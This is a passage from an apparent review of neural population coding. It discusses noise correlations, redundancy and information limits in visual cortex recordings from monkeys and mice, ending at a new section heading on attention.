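Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, recorded from 216 MT neurons in three rhesus monkeys while the animals judged motion. Each monkey watched a patch of flickering dots for two seconds. A set percentage of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest appeared at random places. The monkey then looked towards one of two lights to report the direction. Its threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for it to be right 82 per cent of the time. The experimenters matched the patch's position, size, speed and axis of motion to what each neuron responded to best.

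To define a threshold for the neuron too, they imagined an "antineuron" with the same response statistics but the opposite preferred direction, and a decoder that chose the preferred direction of whichever cell fired more. The recorded spike counts determine how often this decoder would be right at each motion strength.

On average, a neuron's threshold was 1.19 times the monkey's. For 109 of the 216 cells, the curve relating accuracy to motion strength was statistically indistinguishable from the animal's curve on the same trials. In one monkey, the average neuron did slightly better than the animal. One cell had a threshold of 4.7 per cent coherent dots, compared with 13.0 per cent for its monkey.

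Britten and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for why a single MT neuron could rival the monkey. The monkeys kept improving with longer viewing, up to the full two seconds, so counting spikes over the whole period did not favour the neuron. The neurons' responses were just as variable when every trial showed exactly the same dots, so the randomness of the display was not the limit. Earlier experiments had mostly found single neurons far less sensitive than animals, but few of them had fitted the stimulus to the cell. The finding that an MT neuron rivals its monkey therefore applies to a task designed around that neuron.

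Hundreds or thousands of MT cells probably respond usefully to any one patch of dots, so pooling them should make the monkey much better than its individual cells. Britten and colleagues simulated this pooling by drawing responses from the recorded data, summing them in two opposed pools and basing each decision on the larger sum. With only 16 independent neurons in each pool, the simulated threshold fell to a quarter of the monkey's. With a noise correlation of 0.25 within each pool and none between the pools, the threshold never fell below 36 per cent of the monkey's, however many neurons they added. Even with strong correlation and an inefficient rule for summing, the simulation reproduced the monkey's behaviour only when the pools had about four to eight neurons.

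Larger pools became plausible once the simulation included neurons poorly matched to the stimulus, with responses as weak as a tenth of the recorded ones. A single neuron drawn from this mixture had a threshold more than twice the monkey's, and adding neurons to the pool lowered the threshold towards the monkey's. So the monkey's decision depends on a small number of independent signals, which might come from a few independent neurons or from a large pool of partly correlated ones.

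### An average correlation of 0.12

Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of MT neurons simultaneously and found an average correlation of 0.12 between their spike counts. This correlation is weak, since knowing one neuron's count would reduce the variance in the other's by less than 2 per cent.

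By the formula for uniform correlation, however, this correlation makes any number of neurons equivalent to at most 8.3 independent ones. A hundred neurons are already equivalent to 7.8, and adding unlimited further neurons would reduce the error by only another 3 or 4 per cent. Zohary and colleagues concluded that weak correlation can severely limit what a pool of neurons signals, and the hundred-neuron limit suggested for MT comes from this argument. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) likewise argued in *Limits to the temporal fidelity of cortical spike rate signals* that, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.20, unlimited pooling estimates a firing rate only two to three times as accurately as one neuron does.

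With a correlation of 0.12, a large pool of well-matched cells should still be two or three times as sensitive as a single neuron, with a threshold less than half the monkey's. Shared noise therefore explains why the monkeys weren't ten or thirty times more sensitive than their neurons, but not why they were hardly more sensitive at all. Something else must account for the rest, perhaps the poorly matched cells in the simulations, or noise that enters later, when the brain turns the pooled signal into a choice.

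The argument also makes a testable prediction about the monkey's choices. In a pool of a thousand independent neurons, the correlation between one cell's fluctuations and the pool's average would be only 0.03, so that cell's activity would be almost useless for predicting the monkey's decision. If every pair has a noise correlation of 0.12, the correlation with the pool's average is 0.35 for any large pool. A single cell's activity can therefore be detectably linked to the monkey's errors even when the pool is very large.

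Whether the limit holds for other decoders depends on which cells share the noise. In a further analysis of MT recordings, from 107 pairs in three monkeys, the correlation was mostly confined to cells with similar preferred directions and was near zero for pairs with dissimilar tuning. Subtracting one pool from an opposed pool therefore cancels little of the noise. This is the unfavourable arrangement in the theory, so the limit is more believable for MT than it would be from the average correlation of 0.12 alone.

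### The dispute over the size of noise correlations

Ecker, Berens and colleagues (2010), in *Decorrelated neuronal firing in cortical microcircuits*, reopened the question of how strongly nearby neurons are correlated. They implanted a new kind of electrode array long-term in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake macaques. Each site had several contacts close together, making it easier to tell apart the spikes of different cells. Even nearby neurons with similar orientation tuning had almost no correlated variability, with an average correlation of about 0.01 or lower. Ecker and colleagues suggested that either neighbouring cells share only a few per cent of their inputs or the circuit actively removes the correlation.

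This was far below what most laboratories had found. In *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex*, Schulz, Sahani and Carandini (2015) list average correlations from earlier V1 studies of roughly 0.1, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35. Their own average, from 22,705 pairs of V1 neurons in seven anaesthetized cats, was 0.03. For a decoder that averages identical neurons, these correlations imply very different effective population sizes.

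| Average noise correlation | Recording | Most independent neurons the pool can be worth | Neurons needed for 90 per cent of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Highest of the earlier V1 averages | 2.9 | 17 |
| 0.12 | Macaque MT, Zohary and colleagues | 8.3 | 66 |
| 0.03 | Cat V1, Schulz and colleagues | 33 | 291 |
| 0.01 | Macaque V1, approximate upper value for Ecker and colleagues | 100 | 891 |

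Much of the spread in reported correlations comes from how experimenters measured them. Cohen and Kohn (2011) argued this in *Measuring and interpreting neuronal correlations*, a review of the conflicting reports, and the recordings from cat V1 support a good part of their argument.

Firing rate and counting window affect noise correlation because it is the ratio of shared variance to total variance. Suppose the excitability of two cells rises and falls together by 10 per cent from trial to trial, and each cell also has private noise with a variance equal to its average spike count. If each cell fires an average of one spike per window, their noise correlation is 0.01. It rises to 0.09 at 10 spikes and 0.33 at 50, because the shared fluctuation stays at 10 per cent of the average count while the private noise becomes a smaller fraction of it.

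The cat data show both effects. Correlations rose markedly with the pair's firing rate, and the average correlation rose at least tenfold as Schulz and colleagues lengthened the counting window from 10 milliseconds to a second. Their main value of 0.03 is for 100-millisecond windows, whereas the MT experiments counted spikes over two seconds. The window's length stops affecting the correlation once it is much longer than the shared fluctuations. In MT these fluctuations last tens of milliseconds, so counting over one second or two should give similar correlations.

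Spike sorting, the step that assigns each recorded impulse to a cell, can raise or lower the measured correlation. If the software merges five cells into one "neuron" at each of two electrodes, and every pair of real cells has a correlation of 0.05, the two merged units will have a correlation of 0.21, because merging averages out each cell's private noise but keeps the noise the cells share. In the cat recordings, poorly isolated units were more correlated even when they came from different electrodes, and among the worst-isolated pairs isolation was the main determinant of the correlation. Overly strict sorting discards genuine spikes, which lowers firing rates and, with them, correlations.

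Correlations in cat V1 were also weaker between cells that were further apart and between cells with different preferred orientations, as in earlier work. The array's electrodes were at least 400 micrometres apart, and the analysis left out pairs from the same electrode, so it sampled few close neighbours, whereas recording two cells from a single electrode samples only close neighbours.

Brain state adds fluctuations to neural activity that have little to do with the stimulus or with local wiring. Panzeri and colleagues point out that neuromodulators, the chemicals that accompany changes in arousal, can alter the excitability of sensory circuits and the strength of correlations between their neurons. Anaesthesia can have a large effect of this kind, as all the cells in whole regions of cortex drift together between more and less active periods. *Understanding Sensory Information Processing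 Through Simultaneous Multi-area Population Recordings* likewise distinguishes these global modulations from correlations that reflect connections between cells.

These factors do not fully reconcile the two monkey results. Both the MT and V1 recordings came from awake macaques and included neighbouring cells with similar tuning, so neither anaesthesia nor distance explains the gap between 0.12 and 0.01. The remaining possible explanations are firing rates, spike sorting and a real difference between the two areas, but the pairwise data don't show how much each contributes.

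The lower average correlation in V1 is strong evidence against the specific limit of about a hundred neurons, but very weak evidence against a limit in general. In the earlier worked example, jitter capped information with pairwise correlations of just 0.0099, so an average near 0.01 is what similarly tuned neighbours in a capped population of that kind would show. The press release on the V1 work, distributed by the German science news service idw, said that the brain needs fewer neurons than previously assumed to process large amounts of data. That would follow if the cortex took plain averages of similar cells, but it doesn't follow from the low correlations alone.

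### Redundancy measured in bits

Redundancy in bits also counts the overlap between neurons that merely respond to similar things, and several groups measured it in small samples.

Gawne and Richmond (1993), in *How independent are the messages carried by adjacent inferior temporal cortical-neurons*, studied 28 pairs of neurons in behaving rhesus monkeys, in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway where many cells respond to complex shapes. They recorded each pair on one electrode, so the two cells were close neighbours and so the most likely to be copies of each other. One cell's average responses accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in its neighbour's, and the two cells shared about a twentieth of their noise. Yet at least 61 per cent of the pairs showed signs of common or direct connections. Gawne and Richmond proposed that the local circuit keeps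 its cells' tuning different because, with so many shared connections, identical tuning would make signal and noise impossible to separate.

Rolls, Treves and Tovee analysed the responses of 14 face-responsive neurons in macaque temporal cortex to 20 faces. Each neuron added about 60 per cent as much information to the group as it carried alone. They attributed this apparent redundancy to the small number of stimuli, since the group could carry at most 4.3 bits about which of the 20 faces was shown. They judged the data consistent with minimal redundancy if the set of stimuli were large and varied enough.

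The measured redundancy of a pair of cells can depend entirely on the stimulus set. Suppose one noiseless cell fires for anything red and another fires for anything round. If the experimenter shows only a red ball and a blue cube, equally often, both cells carry the same 1 bit, so the pair has a redundancy of 1 bit. If the experimenter adds a red cube and a blue ball and shows all four objects equally often, the unchanged cells still carry 1 bit each, but together they carry 2 bits, so the redundancy is zero.

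Estimated redundancy was much higher in the retina than in the temporal cortex. Puchalla and colleagues (2005), in *Redundancy in the population code of the retina*, used an electrode array to record many salamander ganglion cells at once, with natural and artificial stimuli. The overlap in information within a typical nearby pair was moderate, but it extended to cells up to 500 micrometres apart, so each cell overlapped with many others. From this they estimated the roughly tenfold redundancy mentioned earlier. For example, if a cell shared 15 per cent of its information with each of 60 others, the shares would add up to nine times what the cell itself carries, or ten copies counting its own. The estimate extrapolates from pairs and assumes that the neighbours were sampled fairly. It is still the best evidence among these experiments for large-scale redundancy, because the retina's cells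 are numerous, sit close together and all respond to the same small image.

Narayanan, Kimchi and Laubach (2005), in *Redundancy and synergy of neuronal ensembles in motor cortex*, used groups of neurons in rat motor cortex to predict how the animals would perform in a reaction-time task. They found mostly redundancy. The cells that predicted performance best on their own were not always the ones that contributed most to a group's prediction, so discarding the cells with the lowest individual scores would have removed some useful ones.

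In *Reduction of information redundancy in the ascending auditory pathway*, Chechik and colleagues (2006) played natural sounds to cats and compared redundancy among neurons at three successive stages of hearing, the inferior colliculus in the midbrain, the auditory thalamus and the primary auditory cortex. Neurons in the colliculus were substantially more redundant than those in the thalamus or cortex, mainly because many of them preferred similar sound frequencies. Single cells in the thalamus and cortex each carried somewhat less information, but a smaller share of it duplicated what other cells carried.

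This fits Barlow's original efficient-coding proposal and does not contradict his later revision. The revision concerned unused channel capacity, while the auditory recordings measured how much the information carried by different cells overlaps, which can fall even as the number of cells grows. The recordings measured only the overlap due to similar responses to the sounds, so they do not show how much noise cortical neurons share.

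### From small groups to whole populations

Neither kind of measurement shows how information grows when thousands of neurons act together. In small groups, information grows in much the same way whether or not it is capped in larger populations. In the earlier jitter example, the limiting noise reduced the information in 10 neurons by only about a tenth, which an experimenter could easily miss.

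The way experimenters build such curves can also mislead. They usually average over random groups of recorded cells, and Panzeri and colleagues warn that this can produce a steady rise even when a few cells carry nearly all the information. If only 10 of 100 recorded neurons are informative, a random group of 10 will include one of them on average. Larger groups include more of them, so the curve keeps rising as if all 100 mattered. Choosing the most informative cells first would show that 10 are enough for that task.

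Pairwise correlations, even from many pairs, cannot settle whether information levels off as more neurons are added. *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information*, a 2016 review, stresses that some forms of correlation affect information much more than others, so the average over pairs is the wrong summary. An experimenter who records 107 pairs in separate sessions also measures only 107 of the 22,791 pairwise covariances among those 214 neurons, because the other pairs were never recorded together. Filling in the rest requires an assumption about how correlation depends on tuning and distance, and two assumptions that fit the measured pairs equally well can lead to different conclusions about whether information levels off. Varied slopes among MT cells with the same preferred direction, for instance, might let a decoder remove noise that remains when whole pools are subtracted. Testing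 this requires simultaneous recordings from enough cells to train a decoder on the population itself.

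## Recordings from hundreds to tens of thousands of neurons

Two techniques now record enough cells at once to train a decoder on the population itself. In two-photon calcium imaging, the neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does with every spike. A scanning laser measures each cell's brightness, and software estimates the spikes from it. This method records tens of thousands of cells, but the estimated spike counts are noisier than counts from electrodes. Arrays of fixed electrodes detect spikes directly, from several hundred cells.

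With either technique, experimenters draw random groups of increasing size from the recorded cells, estimate the information in each group, and look for a bend in the curve of information against group size. Nearly all the large recordings show a bend, but estimates of the level the curve approaches vary widely. For gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), estimates of the smallest error achievable with any number of mouse V1 neurons range from about 9 degrees down to a quarter of a degree, and one analysis finds no lower limit. Much of this variation comes from differences between the estimators.

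### Estimating information from too few trials

Linear Fisher information depends on the neurons' slopes and on the noise covariance matrix, and experimenters have to estimate both from a few hundred or a few thousand trials. Errors in either one push the result upward. Random errors in the average counts make two stimuli look further apart than they are. Inverting a covariance matrix estimated from few trials makes the quietest directions look quieter still, so the formula gives them too much weight. For Gaussian noise with the same covariance under both stimuli, the unbiased estimate is

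I = Î (2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2) − 2N/(T δs²)

where Î is the uncorrected value, N the number of neurons, T the number of trials with each stimulus and δs the difference between the stimuli.

The bias can be large. For 300 neurons that carry no information, recorded over 400 trials of each stimulus, the uncorrected formula gives a d' of about 1.55, enough to tell the stimuli apart 78 per cent of the time. Because the bias grows with the number of neurons, it can also make a curve that really bends look straight. The correction breaks down as N approaches 2T, since the estimated matrix then has no inverse. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan and colleagues therefore recorded at least as many trials of each direction as neurons.

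That is impractical with 20,000 neurons. Experimenters with larger recordings usually train a decoder on some of the trials and test it on the rest. A decoder trained on too few trials has imperfect weights, so on average it underestimates the information. The shortfall tends to grow with the number of neurons, which can look just like saturation.

Some experimenters reduce the number of dimensions before decoding. They apply partial least squares to one part of the trials to find a handful of directions in population activity that best separate the two stimuli. They use a second part to estimate the noise covariance within those directions and work out the best weights, then measure d' on the remaining trials. With five directions, the covariance matrix is only five-by-five and easy to estimate well, but the procedure discards any information outside those directions.

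Whether information appears to level off also depends on how it is measured. The percentage of correct decisions levels off at 100 whether or not noise limits information, and information in bits also levels off regardless when there are few possible stimuli. Li and colleagues, who made the earlier estimate for 32 gratings, also applied their method to 11,523 mouse V1 neurons responding to 32 natural images, and 513 neurons brought the information within 1 per cent of its maximum. For a mouse's position on a circular track divided into 32 segments, even all 1,485 recorded hippocampal cells did not get that close. Like the estimate for gratings, these figures cannot show whether shared noise caps the information.

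To extrapolate beyond the recorded population, experimenters usually start from the formula I = I₀/(1 + εI₀). If the noise that does not limit information lets each neuron contribute an average amount c, then I₀ = cN and

1/I = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞

where I∞ is the ceiling, equal to 1/ε. A plot of 1/I against 1/N should be a straight line, and the point where it meets the vertical axis is the error variance that remains with unlimited neurons. If the line passes through zero, the data show no ceiling. The same equation gives the population needed for 95 per cent of the ceiling as 19I∞/c, which is 19 times the number needed for half of it.

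Information estimates for populations of similar size are based on nearly all the same neurons, so fitting them as if they were independent understates the uncertainty. Kafashan and colleagues instead fitted the increase in information with each added neuron, because errors in successive increases are uncorrelated.

### Recordings in which information levels off

They showed awake mice, which had no task to perform, faint gratings at 10 per cent contrast that drifted in one of eight directions for half a second. In four mice and 16 sessions, they imaged between 273 and 386 V1 neurons at a time and measured how well the population separated directions 45 degrees apart. Information (I) grew more slowly than the number of neurons (N), and shuffling the trials made the growth linear. Straight lines fitted 1/I against 1/N almost perfectly, and every line had a positive intercept. The average intercept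 was about 0.023 square radians, which corresponds to an error of roughly 9 degrees.

Kafashan and colleagues predicted that tens of thousands of neurons would carry 95 per cent of the information about direction, and gave 48,000 as a conservative figure. Estimates of the number of neurons in mouse V1 run from 283,000 to 655,500, so 7 to 17 per cent of them would be enough. However, the grating stimulated only part of the visual field. If only the neurons that respond to that part are counted, V1 has between one and ten times as many as this one judgement of direction requires. Kafashan and colleagues also extrapolated from a curve measured on about 330 neurons to a population nearly 150 times as large.

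The most informative neurons depended on which directions were being compared. For any one pair of directions, the best 30 per cent of the recorded cells carried 90 per cent of the information, but the same cells carried only about 55 per cent for a neighbouring pair. When Kafashan and colleagues looked for a subset that would do well across all directions, it needed about as many cells as a random one. A decoder could manage with a fraction of the population, but this did not mean that particular neurons were idle.

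In two further mice, Kafashan and colleagues raised the contrast from 10 to 25 per cent on some trials. Information in the recorded cells clearly increased in four sessions, and the estimated ceiling also rose in three of those. This suggests that the ceiling depends on the quality of the incoming signal. The limit need not come from the eye alone, and they suspect that approximate computations in the brain lose more information than noisy sensors do. The number of neurons needed to reach 95 per cent of the ceiling grew as the 0.28th power of the ceiling, so tripling the ceiling would raise that number by about 36 per cent.

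A Stanford University team recorded more cells at once, up to 2,191 neurons in each of five awake mice, with a microscope they built that scanned four square millimetres of visual cortex using 16 laser beams. The mice saw two moving gratings tilted 30 degrees either way, with 217 to 332 trials of each. Because there were far fewer trials than neurons, the team reduced the activity to five dimensions before computing d'. Correlated noise was already limiting d' in groups of 800 to 1,300 cells, while d' kept growing in shuffled data. With gratings tilted only 6 degrees either way, the fitted curve reached half its ceiling at about 480 neurons.

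They also examined which fluctuations limited the information. The largest fluctuation was almost at right angles to the difference between the stimuli, so it did not reduce the information about them. The fluctuations that did were about ten times weaker, consistent with the theory. Ganguli, one of the team's leaders, suggested in Medical Xpress (2020) that a sensory prosthesis might need to connect to only about 1,000 neuron-like elements, because more might not improve it.

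Information also grew strongly sublinearly outside the visual system, in an experiment from the same year with more than 500 neurons. Eight electrode arrays recorded from two macaques' prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and choice, and a decoder classified whether the monkey was looking left or right. Shuffling made the growth linear, even though the average noise correlation was only about 0.001. If every pair had that correlation, 500 neurons would still be equivalent to 334 independent ones, and a decoder could cancel much of the shared noise anyway.

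The prefrontal neurons' d' was close to 7, however, so an ideal observer of their activity would mistake left for right only about once in 3,000 trials. A ceiling on Fisher information that high would matter only if the same neurons had to support much finer distinctions than a choice between two well-separated targets.

### Recordings with little sign of a limit

In *Scaling of information in large sensory populations*, Cotton and colleagues imaged nearly all of the several hundred neurons in a small volume of mouse V1 while the animals saw five closely spaced orientations. In both awake and anaesthetized mice, information kept growing across the whole range of population sizes, with little sign of saturation. A decoder that ignored noise correlations still recovered most of the information. Cotton and colleagues also fitted the same saturating formula and found a consistently small ε.

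This result is closer to Kafashan and colleagues' than it sounds. If reaching 95 per cent of the information ceiling takes 48,000 neurons, reaching half of it takes about 2,500. A group of 330 neurons would then carry 88 per cent of the information it would carry without limiting noise. That 12 per cent shortfall can be read as little sign of saturation, but with enough trials it can also be detected as a statistically clear bend in the curve. Cotton and colleagues added that many noise components, each weakly aligned with the signal, would produce similar growth, so even a good fit of the saturating formula did not establish what kind of noise was present.

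In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in V1 and higher visual areas of the mouse. They used linear regression to combine thousands of unreliable cells into "super-neurons", weighted sums of activity that were much more consistent than any single cell's response. Using these sums, they distinguished a grating at 45 degrees from one at 46 degrees on 95 per cent of test trials. The discrimination threshold was 0.35 degrees in V1 and 0.37 in the higher areas.

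These thresholds are hard to reconcile with a general floor of several degrees. A decoder that succeeds on held-out trials shows that the information is present, whereas an extrapolated ceiling depends on the assumed curve. In Janelia Research Campus' *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021), Pachitariu, who led the work with Stringer, attributes the conflict with earlier results to method, since more neurons and more stimuli allow finer measurements. Kafashan and colleagues suggest that scan rate also matters, because the large recordings scanned each cell about 3 times a second instead of 30, and the extra measurement noise would delay saturation. That could explain why the curve bends later in the large recordings, but not why their thresholds are so low, because added noise makes decoding worse.

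Part of the gap may also be real, because Kafashan and colleagues used faint gratings, and their contrast experiment shows that the ceiling changes with the stimulus.

### Splitting the population in two

Direct decoding overestimates the floor because the error of any finite population includes private noise that more neurons would average away. A method introduced in 2026 separates the two kinds of noise. It divides the recorded neurons at random into two halves, trains a separate decoder on each half and compares their errors on the same trials. If δ is the error that all the neurons share, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the errors private to each half, the two decoders' errors are

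X₁ = δ + φ₁ and X₂ = δ + φ₂

When δ, φ₁ and φ₂ are independent, the covariance of X₁ and X₂ equals the variance of δ, which is ε in the theory. Repeating the random division many times gives an average and a measure of its reliability.

The jittered population from the theory section shows the advantage of splitting. A decoder of 100 of its neurons has an error variance of 2 square degrees, twice the true floor. If those neurons are split into two halves of 50, each half's error has a private variance of 2 and a shared variance of 1. The covariance between the two halves' errors is therefore 1, which equals the true floor even though neither half decodes well.

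In simulations, the split method's developers compared it with dimension reduction and extrapolation on pairs of stimuli. All the methods worked when the limiting noise was strong and the true ceiling on d' was 2. With ceilings of 6 or 10 and 500 trials per stimulus, dimension reduction underestimated the ceiling and extrapolation gave unstable estimates, while the split method came close to the true value. With far fewer trials, the split method also underestimated the ceiling. Fluctuations that scaled the whole population's responses up and down without limiting information caused little error in its estimates.

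The developers then reanalysed three existing sets of recordings. Head-direction cells, which act as an internal compass, gave the clearest evidence of a limit. In mice with 100 to 200 of these cells recorded at once, an ordinary decoder's error was still falling at the largest population size in most sessions, so the curve alone could not show whether the error had a floor. The split method put the floor at about 8.15 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.74 degrees across the 42 sessions. Such a limit is consistent with the drift expected in a bump attractor network.

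For the prefrontal neurons, the split method gave ceilings on d' between 10.2 and 13.5, well above the roughly 7 that a decoder achieved with the recorded cells but below the original extrapolation. It also showed that the shared error persists over time. With a large population, d' was almost as high for a 40-millisecond window as for a 300-millisecond one, although a decoder using only 25 neurons would gain a great deal from the longer window.

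The third set came from Stringer and colleagues' recordings in mouse V1. When the orientations covered the whole circle, direct decoding of 10,000 to 20,000 cells gave an error of about 2 degrees, and the floor estimated by the split method was 0.82 degrees. In a separate experiment with orientations only between 43 and 47 degrees, the estimated floor was 0.26 degrees. The earlier experiments with a few hundred or a couple of thousand neurons generally implied floors above 5 degrees.

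The paper gives three reasons for this gap. The earlier recordings had roughly a tenth as many neurons, their stimuli were far apart, and their estimators tend to set the floor too high. Population size seems to matter a great deal. Cutting the large recordings down to about the earlier number of cells and applying an ordinary decoder raised the apparent floor to about 4 degrees. Widely spaced stimuli are also a problem because the population's average response follows a curved path as orientation changes, so a straight line between two distant points on that path is a poor guide to the precision at either point.

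This comparison also weakens the case for stopping at 1,000 elements in a prosthesis, because in these recordings at least, going from about 1,000 neurons to more than 10,000 gave a large gain in precision. The recordings don't show whether a patient could use that precision.

The number of trials affects the V1 estimates too. When the developers thinned the narrow-range trials to match the density of the full-circle data, the estimated floor rose from 0.26 to about 0.6 degrees. Decoders trained on sparse data can make similar mistakes in both halves, which the method would count as limiting noise, so some of the 0.82 degrees is probably due to limited data. The remaining difference might arise because the limit itself depends on the range of stimuli the animal has recently seen.

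### No ceiling in the same mice

Moosavi and colleagues analyzed the narrow-range recordings, which came from five mice, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons and around 1,000 trials per degree, and reached the opposite conclusion. They sorted the trials into two groups, below and above 45 degrees, and measured how each noise component's variance and alignment with the signal changed with population size. Both followed power laws. The ceiling exists only if the alignment exponent γ exceeds a critical value, as the theory section described.

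In one mouse, γ was 1.415 and the critical value was 1.859, so information grows roughly as the square root of the number of neurons. After a correction for the limited number of trials, γ averaged 1.26 and the critical value 1.91 across the five mice, and γ stayed below the critical value in every mouse. These averages imply faster growth, roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.71. A hundredfold increase in neurons would multiply the information by about 27, compared with 11 for the single mouse before correction.

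They make two criticisms of the earlier work. First, a saturating formula can fit data from a finite population very well even when information has no ceiling, because the non-limiting part I₀ need not grow linearly. Second, when they applied the Stanford team's dimension reduction to a simulated population with unlimited information, the result still levelled off. The Stanford team had tested their method for this error and found none. They had also checked it against a regression that used all the dimensions, and got the same saturation.

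The two tests simulated different noise. The Stanford model without a limit had independent noise in each cell, with or without one fluctuation common to all cells, and five dimensions are enough for that kind of noise. Moosavi and colleagues' model had noise spread over many components of gradually decreasing size, as in the real recordings, and much of the information was in the small components. The regression may not settle the question, because it penalizes large weights, which reduces the contribution of those same small components.

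Kafashan and colleagues' data support this concern. The noisiest dimensions, which together held 90 per cent of the variance, carried only 59 per cent of the information, and recovering 90 per cent of the information required about 87 per cent of the dimensions. Partial least squares should lose less information because it chooses dimensions by how well they separate the stimuli. Still, a method that keeps five dimensions out of a thousand or more is a weak basis for claiming a ceiling.

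The split method is not immune either. Averaging the two halves' estimates gives one possible decoder for the whole population, and it cannot do better than the best one. Let V(N) be the smallest error variance that N neurons allow. If the decoder of each half is as good as possible, the covariance of their errors must be at least

2V(N) − V(N/2)

If information has a ceiling but otherwise grows linearly, this expression equals ε exactly. If information grows as the square root of N without a ceiling, it equals 0.59V(N), which is positive at every population size but shrinks as neurons are added. A positive covariance therefore shows that growth is sublinear, but it shows a ceiling only if it stays level as the population grows.

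By this test, the full-circle data look more like a ceiling. The estimated floor fell from about 1 degree with a tenth of the neurons to 0.82 degrees with all of them, whereas square-root growth would have allowed a fall of 44 per cent. But errors from sparse training data could also keep the estimate level. In the narrow-range data, which had more trials per degree, the estimate was still falling slowly beyond 5,000 neurons. The method's developers attribute this to the difficulty of measuring such a small floor, but Moosavi and colleagues' analysis also predicts it.

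Their own conclusion also depends on extrapolation. They estimated γ from groups of up to 2,500 neurons, and the conclusion that there is no ceiling requires the power laws to hold at all larger sizes. In their simulations, high values of γ were hard to estimate, and the estimates fell too close to the critical boundary. They also accept that the retina supplies a finite amount of information and that V1 has a finite number of neurons, so "without bound" describes the effect of noise correlations in the cortex, not the precision of vision.

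Researchers still dispute how information grows between the 20,000 neurons that experimenters have recorded and the several hundred thousand in the area. If it kept growing with exponents of 0.52 or 0.71, going from 20,000 to 500,000 neurons would multiply the information by about 5 or 10 and reduce the error two- or threefold. If information has a ceiling, the gain would stop once the error came near its floor. Either way, 25 times as many neurons carry much less than 25 times the information about orientation, so the population is heavily redundant for this variable.

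| Recording | Neurons at once | Variable | Estimator | Growth with population size | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton and colleagues, mouse V1 | Several hundred | Five close orientations | Fit of the saturating formula | Little sign of levelling off | Very small ε |
| Kafashan and colleagues, mouse V1 | 273–386 | Direction, pairs 45° apart | Bias-corrected Fisher information | Sublinear | About 9°; 95% of the ceiling in tens of thousands of neurons |
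| Stanford team, mouse visual cortex | Up to 2,191 | Two gratings, tilted ±30° or ±6° | Five dimensions, held-out trials | Levels off | Half the ceiling at about 480 neurons (±6°) |
| Macaque prefrontal cortex | Over 500 | Looking left or right | Decoding; split halves | Strongly sublinear | d' of 10.2 to 13.5 |
| Mouse head-direction cells | 100–200 | Head direction | Split halves | Decoding error still falling in most sessions | 8.15° |
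| Stringer and colleagues, mouse V1, full circle | 10,000–20,000 | Orientation | Split halves | Decoding error still falling | 0.82° |
| Stringer and colleagues, mouse V1, 43–47° | About 20,000 | Orientation | Split halves; Moosavi and colleagues' power laws | Sublinear | 0.26° by split halves; none by power laws |

### Cortical precision and the mouse's own

The height of the floor determines whether noise in V1 can explain how well a mouse sees. Behavioural thresholds for orientation or direction vary a lot between experiments. Kafashan and colleagues list reports of 6.6 degrees, 10 to 20 degrees and 30 to 40 degrees, and Stringer and colleagues compare their recordings with a threshold of about 29 degrees from another laboratory. A floor near 9 degrees would be in roughly the same range as the animal's thresholds. Kafashan and colleagues and the Stanford team both noted this agreement,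 which made the limiting noise look like the cause of the animal's errors.

A neural threshold of 0.35 degrees no longer agrees with the behavioural thresholds. It is about 80 times smaller than 29 degrees and 19 times smaller than the lowest behavioural threshold. Information is proportional to the inverse square of the threshold, so the recorded cells carried nearly 7,000 times as much information about orientation as the mouse with the 29-degree threshold showed in its behaviour. Stringer and colleagues found that neither stimulus properties nor the animals' arousal could account for the gap.

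The decoder has some advantages over the mouse. It learned from thousands of labelled trials, and it could use the neurons' responses to a grating shown for 750 milliseconds. Mice decide faster. According to *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, they reach their best performance on an orientation task with less than 100 milliseconds of viewing, and near the limit of perception single V1 neurons respond rarely and unreliably. But even if information grew in proportion to viewing time, 7.5 times as much information would improve the threshold only 2.7-fold. Poor motivation could also make a mouse perform worse than its eyesight allows, and we can't distinguish poor motivation from poor eyesight using the percentage of correct choices alone.

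Stringer and colleagues therefore also recorded from mice while they performed a visual discrimination task. If noise in V1 caused the mice's mistakes, the population's fluctuations on each trial should have helped to predict them, but they did not. Activity related to the animals' behaviour arose instead across a network of non-sensory areas. Stringer and colleagues conclude that downstream decoders, not noise in the visual cortex, limit perceptual discrimination in mice. Results from monkeys also suggest this, though less directly. Kafashan and colleagues cite a report that fewer than 7 per cent of V1 neurons had activity significantly correlated with the animal's choice.

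Redundancy in V1 may therefore matter little for behaviour. If the stages after V1 add an independent error that brings the threshold to 29 degrees, the error from V1 makes up about 0.015 per cent of the total variance. If V1's error variance were ten times larger, it would still make up only about 0.15 per cent, and the mouse's performance on this task would hardly change. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that some 75 reliable V1 neurons could match a mouse at judging orientation. By the same reasoning, adding neurons to V1 would hardly improve the animal's accuracy.

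The calculation assumes that the later stages decode V1 well and then add their own noise. They might instead decode it poorly, using weights that serve many purposes but are optimal for none. An experiment's decoder only has to separate gratings near 45 degrees, while a mouse's visual system has to handle every object and scene the animal meets. If its weights are fixed and general-purpose, losing particular neurons could matter more than the calculated 0.015 per cent.

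The mouse's brain may still use fine differences that the mouse fails to report. Stringer and colleagues suggest on their laboratory's page about the work that the precise signal may be a first step in some other computation. Neurons use a lot of energy, and Janelia Research Campus quotes Pachitariu as saying that the right stimulus might make each neuron fire more reliably, though nobody has yet found such a stimulus.

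## Experiments that change the population: training, attention, stimulation and cell loss

If redundancy in the cortex is waste, an animal should perform better when redundancy falls and worse when it rises. Recording from an undisturbed population cannot test this, so experimenters have changed the population, or how the animal uses it, by directing the animal's attention, training it for weeks, driving chosen cells with light and silencing whole areas.

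### Attention and lower noise correlations

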